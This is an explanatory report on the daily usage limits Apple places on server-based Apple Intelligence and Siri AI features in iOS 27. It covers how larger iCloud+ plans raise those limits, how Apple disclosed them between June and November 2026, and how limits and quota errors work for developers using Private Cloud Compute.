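# Apple Intelligence usage limits in iOS 27 and the higher limits for iCloud+ subscribers

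## Apple Intelligence, Siri AI and iCloud+

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. Some of these features run on Apple's servers rather than on the user's device, and Apple limits their daily use. Apple sells its cloud subscription, iCloud+, in plans based on amount of storage, and most of these plans raise that limit.

The usage limits and the higher limits for iCloud+ subscribers are part of iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system, and the matching releases for the iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro. Apple first mentioned the limits on 8 June 2026 and released iOS 27 on 14 September. The higher iCloud+ limits come later, in the 27.3 update. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) reported that developers received the third test version on 30 November and suggested a public release in mid-December.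 At the start of December, most subscribers were still waiting for their higher limits.

### What Apple Intelligence does

Apple released the first version of Apple Intelligence to the public in October 2024. It could proofread and rewrite text, summarise notifications and erase unwanted objects from photos. It was free but worked only on fairly recent devices.

The biggest addition in iOS 27 is Siri AI, which Apple (2026) introduced as an entirely new version of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant since 2011. Unlike the old Siri, which mostly handled short commands, Siri AI can hold a conversation and draw on the user's messages, emails and photos, whatever is on the screen, and the web. A user can ask it to find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, or ask when the next solar eclipse is and then ask follow-up questions. It can also act inside apps, for instance by drafting an email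 or editing and sharing a set of photos. A separate Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them across the user's devices. Siri AI launched as a beta for devices set to English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October.

The original version of Image Playground, Apple's picture generator, made its pictures on the device, in a few illustrated styles. Apple (2026) explained in its June release on Apple Intelligence that the new version produces photorealistic images and almost any other style, using a model that runs on Private Cloud Compute. This is Apple's server system for AI requests that are too heavy for the device. The change matters for the limits because a feature that once cost Apple nothing per picture now needs a server every time somebody uses it. Image generation was the only example Apple gave in June of a feature with a daily limit.

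The Photos app gained two editing tools and an improved version of a third. Spatial Reframing lets the user drag a finished photo to shift its perspective, as though it had been taken from a different position, and an image model fills in only the parts that the shift exposes. Extend adds new picture beyond the photo's original edges, so the user can straighten a crooked horizon without cropping. Clean Up, the existing tool for removing distractions, now fills the gaps more convincingly.

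Many of the other features are smaller. Safari can sort open tabs by topic, and the Passwords app can automatically replace weak passwords on websites. In Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks, users can describe an automation in ordinary words and the app will assemble the steps. The Home app can write a short description of what a security camera recorded.

### Which devices can run it

iOS 27 installs on the iPhone 11 and everything after it, but most of the older phones get none of the new AI. MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026) sorts the phones into three tiers. Those in the lowest run iOS 27 without Apple Intelligence; the ordinary iPhone 15 is among them. Phones in the middle tier have Apple Intelligence and Siri AI. The top tier adds Apple's most powerful on-device model, which brings more accurate dictation and a Siri voice whose pace and expressiveness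 the user can adjust.

The table gives the devices that Apple listed in June 2026.

| Device | Apple Intelligence and Siri AI | Most powerful on-device model as well |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max; iPhone 16 models or later | iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro, iPhone 17 Pro Max |
| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro); models with an M1 chip or later | M4 chip or later, with at least 12 GB of memory |
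| Mac | MacBook Neo; models with an M1 chip or later | M3 chip or later, with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Vision Pro | All models | M5 model (expressive voices only) |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby | None |

Apple made this list before it launched the iPhone 18 Pro and the folding iPhone Duo. The top tier for iPhones starts with the A19 Pro chip, so later phones with that chip or a newer one also belong in it.

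Somebody with an iPhone 13 who pays for a large iCloud+ plan gets no extra AI use on that phone, because it doesn't support Apple Intelligence. Owners of top-tier phones are still subject to the limits. The features that Apple attributes to the larger on-device model are voices and dictation, while Image Playground generates its pictures on a server for every phone.

### iCloud+ and Apple One

Before iOS 27, iCloud+ was chiefly a way to buy storage. Every Apple customer gets 5 GB of iCloud space free for photos, files and device backups, and iCloud+ supplies more. Apple's *What is iCloud+?* gives five plan sizes: 50 GB, 200 GB, 2 TB, 6 TB and 12 TB. Subscribers also get a handful of extras:

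- iCloud Private Relay hides the user's internet address and browsing activity in Safari.
- Hide My Email creates random email addresses that forward to the user's real inbox, so that a shop or newsletter never learns the real one.
- HomeKit Secure Video records footage from home security cameras and lets the owner watch it from anywhere.
- Custom Email Domain lets people use a domain name of their own with Apple's mail service.
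- Apple Invites creates event invitations and keeps track of the replies.

A subscriber can share any plan with up to five family members at no extra cost, according to Apple's *iCloud+* product page.

Apple describes these extras as part of iCloud+ in general. The 50 GB and 12 TB plans both include Hide My Email, and the larger plans mainly add storage. AI usage limits, however, depend on the size of the plan. On 16 November, *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) reproduced Apple's support page on the limits, where a table lists the same limit for the 50 GB plan as for no plan. The increases start at 200 GB and grow with larger plans, so "most iCloud+ plans" means four of the five.

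MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier*, published in the months before the release, suggested that iCloud+ was becoming an AI plan that also includes storage. This is clearly too strong for the 50 GB plan but more plausible for the larger ones. Even so, people who already paid for 2 TB to store their photos will get the extra AI use without having sought it.

Apple One bundles several Apple subscriptions, such as Apple Music and Apple TV, on a single bill, and every version includes iCloud+. In the United States, the Family bundle comes with 200 GB and costs $25.95 a month, while Premier comes with 2 TB and costs $37.95. Soon after the June announcement, MacRumors' *'Apple One' Subscribers Will Receive Two New Perks on iOS 27* reasoned that both bundles should carry the higher limits. The table Apple published in November is consistent with that, since it lists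 higher limits for both 200 GB and 2 TB.

Availability also varies by country. According to Apple's June software overview, *WWDC26* (2026), Siri AI would initially be unavailable in the European Union on iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, but available there on Mac and Vision Pro. The same release excluded China from Siri AI and the other new features while Apple worked through regulatory requirements. MacRumors has since reported that the 27.3 beta brings Apple Intelligence to China. In the United Kingdom, the features are available but the higher limits for iCloud+ subscribers are not, according to MacRumors' November report, *Apple Says iCloud+ Plans Will Not Include Increased Siri AI Usage* (2026).

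### Running a model on the phone and on a server

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. To produce even a short reply, a processor has to do billions of small calculations with those numbers. It matters a great deal to Apple whose machine does these calculations.

When the model runs on the phone, the owner pays for the chip and the electricity, so an extra request costs Apple practically nothing and there is little reason to count requests. The data can also stay on the device. Call Context, another iOS 27 feature, works this way. When a user calls an airline, the Phone app searches the user's mail and shows the booking confirmation code, and Apple states that all of this happens on the device. However, the model has to fit into the phone's memory alongside everything else that is running, which rules out the largest and most capable models. The 12 GB requirement in the table above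 is an example of this constraint.

A server has room for a much larger model than a phone does. The phone sends the request to a data centre, where the answer is generated and sent back. This requires an internet connection, and personal data leaves the phone. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute does not store the data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can check this.

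Apple pays for the computing that gives users better results, and its costs rise with use. Each request occupies part of an expensive processor for a short time and uses electricity for the calculation and for cooling. Apple also needs enough machines for the busiest hour of the day, even though some stand partly idle at night.

Apple has not published what a server request costs. If the cost were, hypothetically, a tenth of a cent, a person who makes 20 requests a day would cost Apple about 60 cents a month, and a person who makes 500 a day would cost $15, or 25 times as much. The price of the phone does not reflect this difference. MacRumors called the server models "undoubtedly more expensive to run". This is the outlet's inference, not an Apple figure, but it is almost certainly correct.

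This problem is smaller for storage. A customer with a 200 GB plan can't store more than 200 GB, so Apple knows the maximum cost of serving that customer before it sells the plan. AI requests have no such limit unless the provider sets one.

Many features use both on-device processing and Private Cloud Compute, so users cannot easily tell where a request is handled. Siri AI, for example, searches a person's own content using an index that works entirely on the device, but its models run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute. Two questions to Siri AI may therefore cost Apple very different amounts.

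### Usage limits and missing features

A usage limit caps how much a person can use a feature within a set period, in this case a day. Anyone with a supported device can use the feature until they reach the cap. Under Apple's usage terms for Apple Intelligence, the feature may then stop working or work in a reduced form until the limit resets, while other features on the device keep working. For example, someone who reaches the Image Playground limit in the afternoon can still edit an email with Apple Intelligence, and can use Image Playground again after the reset without paying. For Siri AI, Apple says that only "advanced requests" pause and that simple tasks such as setting a timer remain available, as Hackett noted.

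Other features are unavailable without the right plan, and waiting does not make them available. In Shortcuts, for example, automations can use AFM Cloud Pro, one of Apple's server models, but Apple's November table lists this feature as "Not available on this plan" for people with no plan or the 50 GB plan.

The AI features for home security cameras are another example. In September, Apple's support page offered features such as video summaries only on iCloud+ plans of 2 TB or more, with the 2 TB plan covering a single camera. Apple had been less specific in June, when it mentioned the camera features and the higher limits in the same sentence and wrote that "most" iCloud+ plans included both. MacRumors therefore expected the camera features to reach subscribers of both the Family and the Premier bundle. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Home Features Require 2TB iCloud+ Plan in iOS 27* (2026)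 corrected this in July. Under those terms, a family with the 200 GB bundle would get a higher daily limit for Siri AI and image generation, but no AI descriptions from its cameras.

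## How Apple disclosed the limits

Apple announced the limits in June 2026, confirmed in September that they would cover Siri AI, and explained in November how much more each iCloud+ plan would allow. It has never published how many requests a person gets for free. It also changed its wording, which has made it hard to tell when the limits begin.

### The June announcement

Apple disclosed the limits on 8 June 2026, the opening day of its annual Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where it previews the next versions of its software. They appear in that day's press release, in the middle of a long closing list headed "Availability", just after the supported devices. Apple wrote that some features, including image generation, "have daily usage limits because they rely on powerful ...". It added that most iCloud+ plans would give "increased access" and bring Apple Intelligence to home cameras.

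Apple also announced the limits on stage. Craig Federighi, who runs software engineering at the company, ended the tour of new features in Apple's *Keynote* (2026) by promising that they would be free. He then said the same two sentences that appear in the press release, nearly word for word. They were easy to miss in a 75-minute presentation, but Apple clearly didn't disclose the limits only in the small print.

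The note left out most of what a customer would want to know before paying for a larger plan. Apple didn't say how many images a person could make in a day, how much "increased access" was, or which plans "most" covered. It gave image generation as an example of a limited feature but didn't say which others had limits. Siri AI took up a large part of the same presentation, but Apple didn't mention it in the note, so it was unclear whether conversations with Siri would count toward the limits.

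One day after Apple disclosed the limits, MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* noted the word "most" and suggested that the cheapest plan, 50 GB for $0.99 a month, might not qualify, which turned out to be right. *Apple WWDC 2026 recap* (2026), published on 11 June by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, also mentioned usage caps that people could expand through iCloud+. On the same day, MacRumors discussed iCloud+ as Apple's possible paid AI plan.

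Anyone who dates the limits to July 2026 is therefore about a month late.

### July and August

Several articles in July presented the higher limits as a new benefit, although Apple had already described them in a June note. MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage Get Two New Perks*, published on 2 July, listed them as one of the two perks, alongside the camera features. The article relied on Apple's note and had no new facts about the limits, but it included a guess that both perks would probably require at least the 200 GB plan, which costs $2.99 a month.

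Five days later, Pandey (2026) reported in *This Apple Intelligence feature won’t work unless you pay for 2TB iCloud+* that the latest macOS 27 beta restricted AI summaries of Home camera footage to subscribers with the 2 TB plan. On 15 July, MacRumors noted in *iPhone Users Who Pay for 2TB+ of iCloud Storage* (2026) that this requires a subscription costing at least $9.99 a month in the US. Apple released the first public beta of iOS 27 the same week.

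The camera requirement made the June note harder to interpret. If the same plans included both benefits, as the note seemed to imply, the higher limits would also require a plan with at least 2 TB. That would still fit the word "most", because three of Apple's five plans have 2 TB or more. By 29 July, MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage* had dropped the 200 GB estimate and treated the question as open.

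Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, mentioned paid upgrades for AI use on the company's July earnings call. According to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27*, Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, responded that the plan "isn't new" and had been in place since WWDC. He added that 2 TB plans have higher limits for Siri AI as well as for Apple Intelligence features.

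The remark about Siri AI was the most valuable information to come out in July, because Apple didn't confirm until September that its assistant would have a limit. Gurman was right that 2 TB plans get higher limits, but some readers may have taken this to mean that smaller plans don't. Apple's November table lists an increase for the 200 GB plan too.

Apple disclosed little more in August. The fifth developer beta of iOS 27 started to show subscribers how many of their cameras qualified for AI summaries, but MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for Enough iCloud Storage* (2026) noted on 11 August that Apple still hadn't listed the usage limits for each plan. The outlet expected Apple to list them by the time iOS 27 left beta testing in September. Apple didn't publish any until November, and then it gave them only as multiples.

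### The fine print of 9 September

At its "Surprise and Shine" event for new iPhones and watches on 9 September, Apple repeated that some features would have limits, again without giving figures. It published a support page about the limits later that day. 9to5Mac's *Apple shares more details about Apple Intelligence usage limits and terms* described both the statement and the page. Apple also put a note about the limits in its announcement of the new watches' health features, where few people would look for it. Apple World Today quoted the note in full.

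Both texts named Siri AI, which was Apple's first confirmation that its assistant would have a limit. This limit could affect almost anyone who talks to their phone, whereas a limit on image generation matters mostly to people who enjoy making pictures. Both texts also listed the photo editing tools, Image Playground and the server models in Shortcuts. Apple had previously given only one example, and it said the new list was incomplete.

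Apple also changed how it described getting more use. In June, it had described increased access as part of most iCloud+ plans. In September, it wrote that increased access would be available "for a fee", and the support page mentioned iCloud+ only in connection with home cameras. A subscriber who read only this page might well have expected a new charge on top of iCloud+. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* noted that Apple had not explained what the fee would be or how it would charge it, and reminded readers of the June promise. In hindsight, the fee appears to be the price of a large enough iCloud+ plan.

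The two September texts also differ on when the limits apply. In the watch announcement, Apple wrote that the features "are subject to daily usage limits", with only the extra access still to come. On the support page, it wrote that it would implement limits "in the future". Apple published both on the same day and, as far as anyone has reported, never explained the difference.

Apple's usage terms for Apple Intelligence also contain a restriction that is much vaguer than a daily limit. 9to5Mac quoted a passage in which Apple reserves the right to slow down or suspend "excessive, abusive, automated, fraudulent, illegal or otherwise unreasonable use". Apple decides what is unreasonable, and it may consider how much and how often somebody uses a feature, how complex the requests are and how busy its servers are. Apple could therefore restrict a very heavy user from the day iOS 27 came out,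 even if it had not yet switched on any daily limit.

### From the launch to the November page

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September. Three days later, Christoffel (2026), in *iCloud+ subscribers just got new benefits in iOS 27*, wrote that subscribers now had higher limits. He cited the June press release, which gave no date for the increase, and did not report testing the limits on a device. His claim was almost certainly premature, because Apple later wrote that the increases start with iOS 27.3. He also listed the Home camera features as new, and he may have been right about those, since Apple's September support page described them as already available on the larger plans.

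Apple then released iOS 27.2 on 26 October and the smaller 27.2.1 on 9 November. On 16 November, it released the second beta of 27.3 and rewrote its support page. According to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026), every device on this beta gets a free daily allowance for the AI features that run on Apple's servers.

The new page finally connected the limits to particular iCloud+ plans. For each plan from 200 GB upwards, Apple gave the higher limit as a multiple of a "Standard Device Limit", the free daily allowance for each device, but didn't say how large that allowance is. Hackett compared the table to a "Bezos chart", a joking name for a chart that leaves out the numbers. He had a point, since subscribers can compare the plans but can't work out how many requests each one allows or whether the free allowance would have been enough.

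Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027* quotes another part of the page, where Apple promises to notify users when they reach the Siri AI limit. They can then wait for the reset or upgrade to an eligible plan to get advanced requests back.

The table compares the two versions of the page.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When limits apply | Apple "will implement" them "in the future" | Apple "implements daily usage limits" |
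| What each limit covers | A feature | A category of features |
| How long the user waits | An unspecified "time out period" | Until the daily limit resets |
| What stops working | The whole feature | In Siri AI, only advanced requests |
| How to get more | Pay an unspecified fee | Have an eligible iCloud+ plan, starting with the 27.3 release |
| Size of the free allowance | Not given | Not given, although Apple calls the Siri AI limit "generous" |

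Most of the changes are good for users. They now know that the limit resets daily, that reaching it won't disable Siri altogether, and that iCloud+, which many of them already have, allows more use. But the word "generous" helps little, because nobody can check it without a number.

Apple kept two parts of the page almost unchanged. It still says the limits are meant to keep the service reliable for everyone, and it still reserves the right to vary them according to the complexity of requests, demand on its systems, its own policies and "other factors". Neither version commits Apple to a fixed allowance, so even if Apple did publish a number, a user might get less on a busy day.

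Two days after the rewrite, AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) reported that Apple was withholding the increases from subscribers in some countries and had not explained why. Apple had said in June that features might vary by region, but it did not indicate in its note on the limits that people in some countries could pay for a qualifying plan without getting the extra use.

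### Which limits applied before 27.3

Apple's statements leave it unclear whether people using iOS 27 had a daily limit between 14 September and the 27.3 release.

AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) takes the November page to mean that the limits themselves begin with 27.3. Hackett also described them as "coming". Viticci placed them later still, in 2027, but this looks like a misunderstanding of the page's phrase "2027 software releases". That is Apple's collective name for iOS 27 and its companion releases, which have been out since September 2026, and it doesn't indicate the year the limits start.

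AppleInsider's reading depends on an ambiguous sentence. Apple wrote that some features have limits and that eligible iCloud+ plans give increased access, "starting with the 27.3 release". That phrase could apply to the limits or only to the increased access. Because it comes right after the words about iCloud+ plans, the more natural reading is that the increased access starts with 27.3 and that Apple doesn't say when the limits began.

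There is some evidence that no limits applied in the autumn. On the September support page, Apple said the limits would come later and promised "enhanced access" to the server features with the new software. This could describe an introductory period in which Apple let people use the features freely while it monitored demand, though Apple never called it that.

The evidence on the other side seems a little stronger. Apple used the present tense for the limits in June, in the watch announcement and again in November, when 27.3 was still in testing. The June wording is weak evidence because Apple had not yet released the software it was describing. The watch announcement is stronger evidence because it came out only five days before iOS 27. Cult of Mac's *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (2026) reported on 2 December that, according to a leak, 27.3 might drastically cut the daily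 limits, which implies that they already existed. Apple has not confirmed the leak.

The most likely explanation is that iOS 27 launched with a limit so high that few people reached it, and that Apple is saving the tighter limits for 27.3. This would fit the leak and most of Apple's wording, and explain why the September page referred to future limits. But this is an inference, and there may have been no daily limit at all.

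Going by Apple's November page, no iCloud+ plan raised the daily limits before iOS 27.3. So someone who paid for 12 TB in October had the same daily limit for Siri AI, if there was one, as someone who paid nothing.

### The release of 27.3

Apple had not released 27.3 to the public as of 7 December 2026. The third public beta came out on 1 December, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). The update changes Safari, lets Siri AI do more in Apple's own apps, and lets developers create new actions for Siri. The update that starts the iCloud+ increases will therefore also give people more reasons to use Siri AI, and more of them will probably reach the limit.

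On 7 December, Apple sent developers the release candidates for iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 (MacRumors, *Apple Seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates*, 2026). A release candidate is the version Apple intends to publish unless testers find more bugs. Hardy (2026), in *Here's when Apple will launch iOS 27.3*, expected the final version within days. Until it arrives, only people who install the test versions can use the new allowances.

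## Which requests count toward the limit

Broadly, a request counts if it needs one of Apple's server models and belongs to a feature that Apple limits. Making a picture in Image Playground always counts, but only some Siri AI requests do. It can be hard to tell which requests count, because software on the device determines where each one is processed and Apple hasn't described any on-screen indicator that shows this.

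### From the request to the answer

Suppose a user asks Siri AI when to leave for a friend's party. Models on the device turn the speech into text and, if necessary, interpret what is on the screen. Software called the System Orchestrator then coordinates the rest. It can search an index of the user's content for the invitation, check what is on the screen, and use actions that other apps make available, such as sending a message. Federighi described the orchestrator to journalists after the June keynote, in a talk that 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI in iOS 27* quotes at length.

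The orchestrator also picks the model. The device can handle some Siri requests by itself, but for what Federighi called "a more sophisticated question" the orchestrator contacts Private Cloud Compute. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that the choice depends on how complex the request is and what personal context it requires. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple wants to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. Neither executive mentioned the daily limit, so there is no sign that the orchestrator keeps borderline requests on the device to save the owner's allowance.

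For questions about current events, Siri also gets facts from Apple's World Knowledge Service. Apple hasn't said whether a lookup there counts toward the limit by itself. A model on the device produces the voice that reads the answer aloud, whichever model writes the answer.

Other features always run in the same place. On its privacy page of 14 September 2026, Apple gives Priority Notifications, which ranks notifications by importance, as an example of a feature that runs entirely on the device, and Image Playground as an example of one that runs entirely off it.

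When a user types a common phrase, the device can fetch a ready-made image or Genmoji (a custom emoji) from a database on Apple's servers, using a cryptographic method that hides the search from Apple. These requests probably don't count toward the limit because no model has to generate anything, although Apple hasn't confirmed this.

### What Private Cloud Compute does with a request

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 and at first ran it only on its own chips, in its own data centres. The system doesn't store the content of requests, but Apple may record the approximate size of each request and response, which features were used and how long the work took. Apple says it doesn't link this information to the user's Apple Account and that the information doesn't reveal what the user asked.

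A daily limit also requires some record of how much each person or device has used. Apple can keep this record without breaking its privacy promise, since a server can add one to a total without storing the question. But Apple tells developers that it uses the user's iCloud account to count requests, and its privacy page doesn't explain how it keeps that count separate from other information about the requests.

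In June, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding work. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple keeps complete control of the software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the system, so that nobody can secretly add a compromised machine.

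NVIDIA supplies Blackwell processors with a feature called confidential computing, which isolates data while the processor is working on it so that even the people who run the servers can't read it. Apple acknowledged in June that the protections on Google's servers were incomplete and said it would add the rest during the summer.

Apple's limits don't depend on whether a request runs on Apple's servers or Google's. Requests that run on Google's servers still go through Private Cloud Compute, and the November list of limited features includes models that run on each company's servers.

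### Apple's five models

On 8 June 2026, Apple described the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models on its machine-learning research site. This generation has two models for devices and three for servers.

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion | General tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time | Expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
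| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple chips in Private Cloud Compute | Not given | Most server work |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple chips in Private Cloud Compute | Not given | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres | Not given | Complex reasoning, tasks that take several steps and use other software |

AFM 3 Core Advanced is an attempt to get around a phone's memory limits. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, which is much larger than the phone's working memory. For each request, a small part of the model selects the sections likely to help, and the phone loads only those.

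Apple calls AFM 3 Cloud the "workhorse" of its server models. Subramanya said Apple had optimised it for speed and running cost. It probably answers most of the Siri AI questions that leave the device, but Apple hasn't published how Siri divides requests between AFM 3 Cloud and the Pro model.

Apple's graders compared the new models with those from 2025. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and its predecessor on 8.7%. The on-device model improved less, with graders preferring AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of prompts and the older model on 23.3%. AFM 3 Cloud Pro scored about 10% higher than AFM 3 Cloud for overall satisfaction with text answers.

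These results suggest that the server models improved more in a year than the basic device model did. But Apple published no direct comparison between AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Cloud, so it is hard to say how much worse answers get when a user runs out of server requests and an app has to switch to the device model.

### Google's part in the models

In January 2026, Google and Apple said in a joint statement that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and its chatbot. Yet at the June talk, Federighi said, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none."

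The two statements are compatible because Federighi was talking about Google's finished products. He said Apple doesn't use the Gemini models that Google offers its own customers, the Gemini app's code, or Google Search as its source of knowledge. He also called Apple's models a product of its collaboration with Google.

Subramanya said that Apple trained AFM 3 Cloud, the image model and the two device models on its own data, then refined them with the outputs of Google's most advanced Gemini models. In this technique, called distillation, a model learns partly by imitating the answers of a stronger one. From Subramanya's account, MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* concluded that the server models are not Gemini models.

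That seems right for the four models Subramanya described, but it is less certain for AFM 3 Cloud Pro. He left this model out of his explanation and said only that its quality is similar to that of the best Gemini models. Apple's security team wrote that the company had used "the technologies behind" Gemini for the whole family, which could mean more than distillation. The Pro model may be more closely related to Gemini than the others are, but Apple hasn't said so.

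This makes no difference to the daily limit. Siri AI sends its requests to Apple's system, and Apple counts them. Google's Gemini app is a separate service, so conversations there shouldn't reduce the Apple allowance.

### The four categories

On its support page as rewritten in November 2026, Apple names four categories of features with daily limits.

**Siri AI** is the broadest category, though its limit pauses only advanced requests.

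**Images** covers Image Playground and three tools in Photos: Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing. Someone who never makes AI pictures can therefore still use this allowance by removing strangers from holiday photos. In September, Apple still listed the photo tools and Image Playground separately. Grouping them makes technical sense because the same server model, ADM 3 Cloud, creates and edits pictures. For some jobs, including Spatial Reframing, Apple adds an adapter, a small component trained for that task.

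**Workflows and automation** covers shortcuts that use AFM Cloud or AFM Cloud Pro. AFM Cloud Pro requires a large enough iCloud+ plan. A shortcut can include a step that sends text to a model, for example to summarise a document before saving it. Unlike the other categories, shortcuts can run automatically, so one set to call AFM Cloud every hour would make 24 server requests a day. Apple's list doesn't mention shortcuts that use only the on-device model.

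Requests from **third-party apps** count toward the limit when they use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute. Requests that use an app's own AI, or AI it buys from another company, don't count.

Apple introduces the four categories with "include, but aren't limited to", as Viticci quotes it, so other features may also count. Apple also writes in its usage terms that "current and future Apple Intelligence Features may be subject to usage limits", which would allow it to limit even features that run on the device.

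Of the features that the list leaves out, Genmoji is the most likely to count toward the limit. Apple wrote in June that ADM 3 Cloud generates Genmoji, so making a new one requires the same server model as Image Playground. Apple probably limits both, but it hasn't said which category Genmoji belongs to.

### Everyday and advanced Siri requests

Apple distinguishes everyday Siri requests from advanced ones mainly through examples. In its November text, Apple gives "Text Mark that Annika’s party is at 123 Main Street" as an everyday request. The matching advanced request also asks Siri to tell Mark when they need to leave home to arrive on time.

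Both requests end with a text message to Mark about the same party. In the everyday version, the user includes the address, so Siri only has to interpret the sentence, find Mark in the contacts and send the message.

The advanced version leaves most of the work to Siri:

1. It has to find the party's address, perhaps in an old message or a calendar entry.
2. It needs the time the party starts and the location of the user's home.
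3. It has to estimate the journey and subtract it from the start time. If the party starts at 7:00 and the drive takes 35 minutes, they need to leave at 6:25.
4. It then has to write a message with the address and the departure time, and send it to Mark.

A user who checked the route in Maps first could say, "Text Mark that we need to leave at 6:25." Judging by Apple's examples, this would be an everyday request. The classification seems to depend on how much Siri has to work out, rather than which app it uses or what the message is about.

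Apple's other example of an advanced request is adding a summary of a note about a San Francisco trip to an email draft. Siri has to find the right note, summarise it and put the result into the email the user is writing. None of these steps is especially difficult, and Apple's on-device models have been summarising notifications since 2024. A request may therefore count as advanced because it combines several steps.

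The Chinese report *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (IT之家, 2026), which summarises MacRumors' coverage of the 27.3 beta, describes the limited Siri requests as complex ones that depend on cloud processing and says that single-step requests remain free. This is a helpful rule of thumb, but Apple is less specific. It calls advanced requests "more complex" and doesn't say that every everyday request runs on the device.

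Apple also promises only that everyday requests will still work after the user reaches the limit. Hackett takes this to mean that these requests don't count toward the limit, and he includes creating calendar events among them. He is probably right, because it would make little sense to count timers toward a limit that doesn't block them.

Many ordinary Siri AI requests don't clearly match any of Apple's examples. A request for the date of the next solar eclipse is a single short question, but answering it requires outside knowledge. Finding a hotel confirmation number requires searching personal emails, but the index for that search is on the device. Apple hasn't said whether either request is advanced, though it encourages people to ask questions like these.

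### What the limit means for developers

Apple lets other companies build its models into their apps through the Foundation Models framework, a set of programming tools. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* lists use of the device model as "Unlimited" and use of the server model as "Limit per day". A developer can switch from one to the other by changing a single line of code.

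The server model can take in about 32,000 word fragments at once, or very roughly 24,000 English words, according to a video from Apple's June conference (Apple, 2026). The device model can take in about 4,000, or 8,000 on newer devices with iOS 27. The server model can also reason before it answers, at a light, moderate or deep level. At the deep level, this hidden reasoning may be longer than the answer.

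Apple counts these requests toward the daily limit on the user's iCloud account and charges the developer nothing for them. This helps developers of small apps, who would otherwise need to pay an AI company for every request and might have to charge a subscription to cover the cost.

But it also means that developers choose how much AI their apps use, while the usage counts toward the user's limit. A developer could send every request to the server at the deepest reasoning level without being billed, and the user would reach the limit sooner. Apple tries to discourage this by advising developers to test the on-device model first and to use the server only if the feature needs it.

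Most well-known apps can't use this arrangement. According to Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*, developers must have Apple's permission, belong to the App Store Small Business Program, and have fewer than two million first-time downloads for each of their apps. If an app passes that download threshold, its developer has six months to move to another provider.

Google's *Bringing the latest Gemini models to Apple developers* (2026) announced that apps can call Gemini models through the same framework from iOS 27 onwards. Because these are not Apple's models, requests to them do not count toward Apple's limits.

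When a user has no server requests left, the next request fails and the app receives a `quotaLimitReached` error. Apple distinguishes this from a rate limit, which stops an app that sends requests too quickly and ends after a short wait rather than at the daily reset.

The framework is also supposed to let the app check whether the user is below, close to or past the limit, and sometimes when the allowance will reset. Apple recommends a label that stays on the screen, with a button that opens the upgrade options, rather than an alert the user can dismiss. The app can also switch to the on-device model, which would let it keep handling shorter documents or simpler questions.

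Developers have found that the warning doesn't always work. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?* (2026), a discussion on Apple's developer forum, the user vocaro described sending hundreds of test requests from a beta version of macOS 27. Apple's server refused further requests after the 786th of the day. All 1,517 of the app's status checks that day showed that it was below the limit and not close to it.

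The first refusal was a rate-limit error, although the developer had spaced out the requests, and the block was still in place 40 minutes later. In a second test, the developer received `quotaLimitReached`, but the status check was still wrong. Apple's staff asked for the logs and suggested sending fewer, longer requests. Few real users would send hundreds of short requests in a day, but any app that relies on the status check to warn people could have the same problem.

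Another developer reported the same mismatch after the beta, on the public macOS 27.0.1 on 16 October, after about 450 requests. Service returned the next morning. The app now ignores the status reading and switches to the on-device model when it gets the error.

The October report is also the best evidence that Apple was enforcing some kind of daily limit before 27.3. It concerns one developer's app on a Mac, so it doesn't show that Siri AI had a limit then, but it makes it much less likely that every server feature had been unlimited since launch.

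### Can users tell beforehand?

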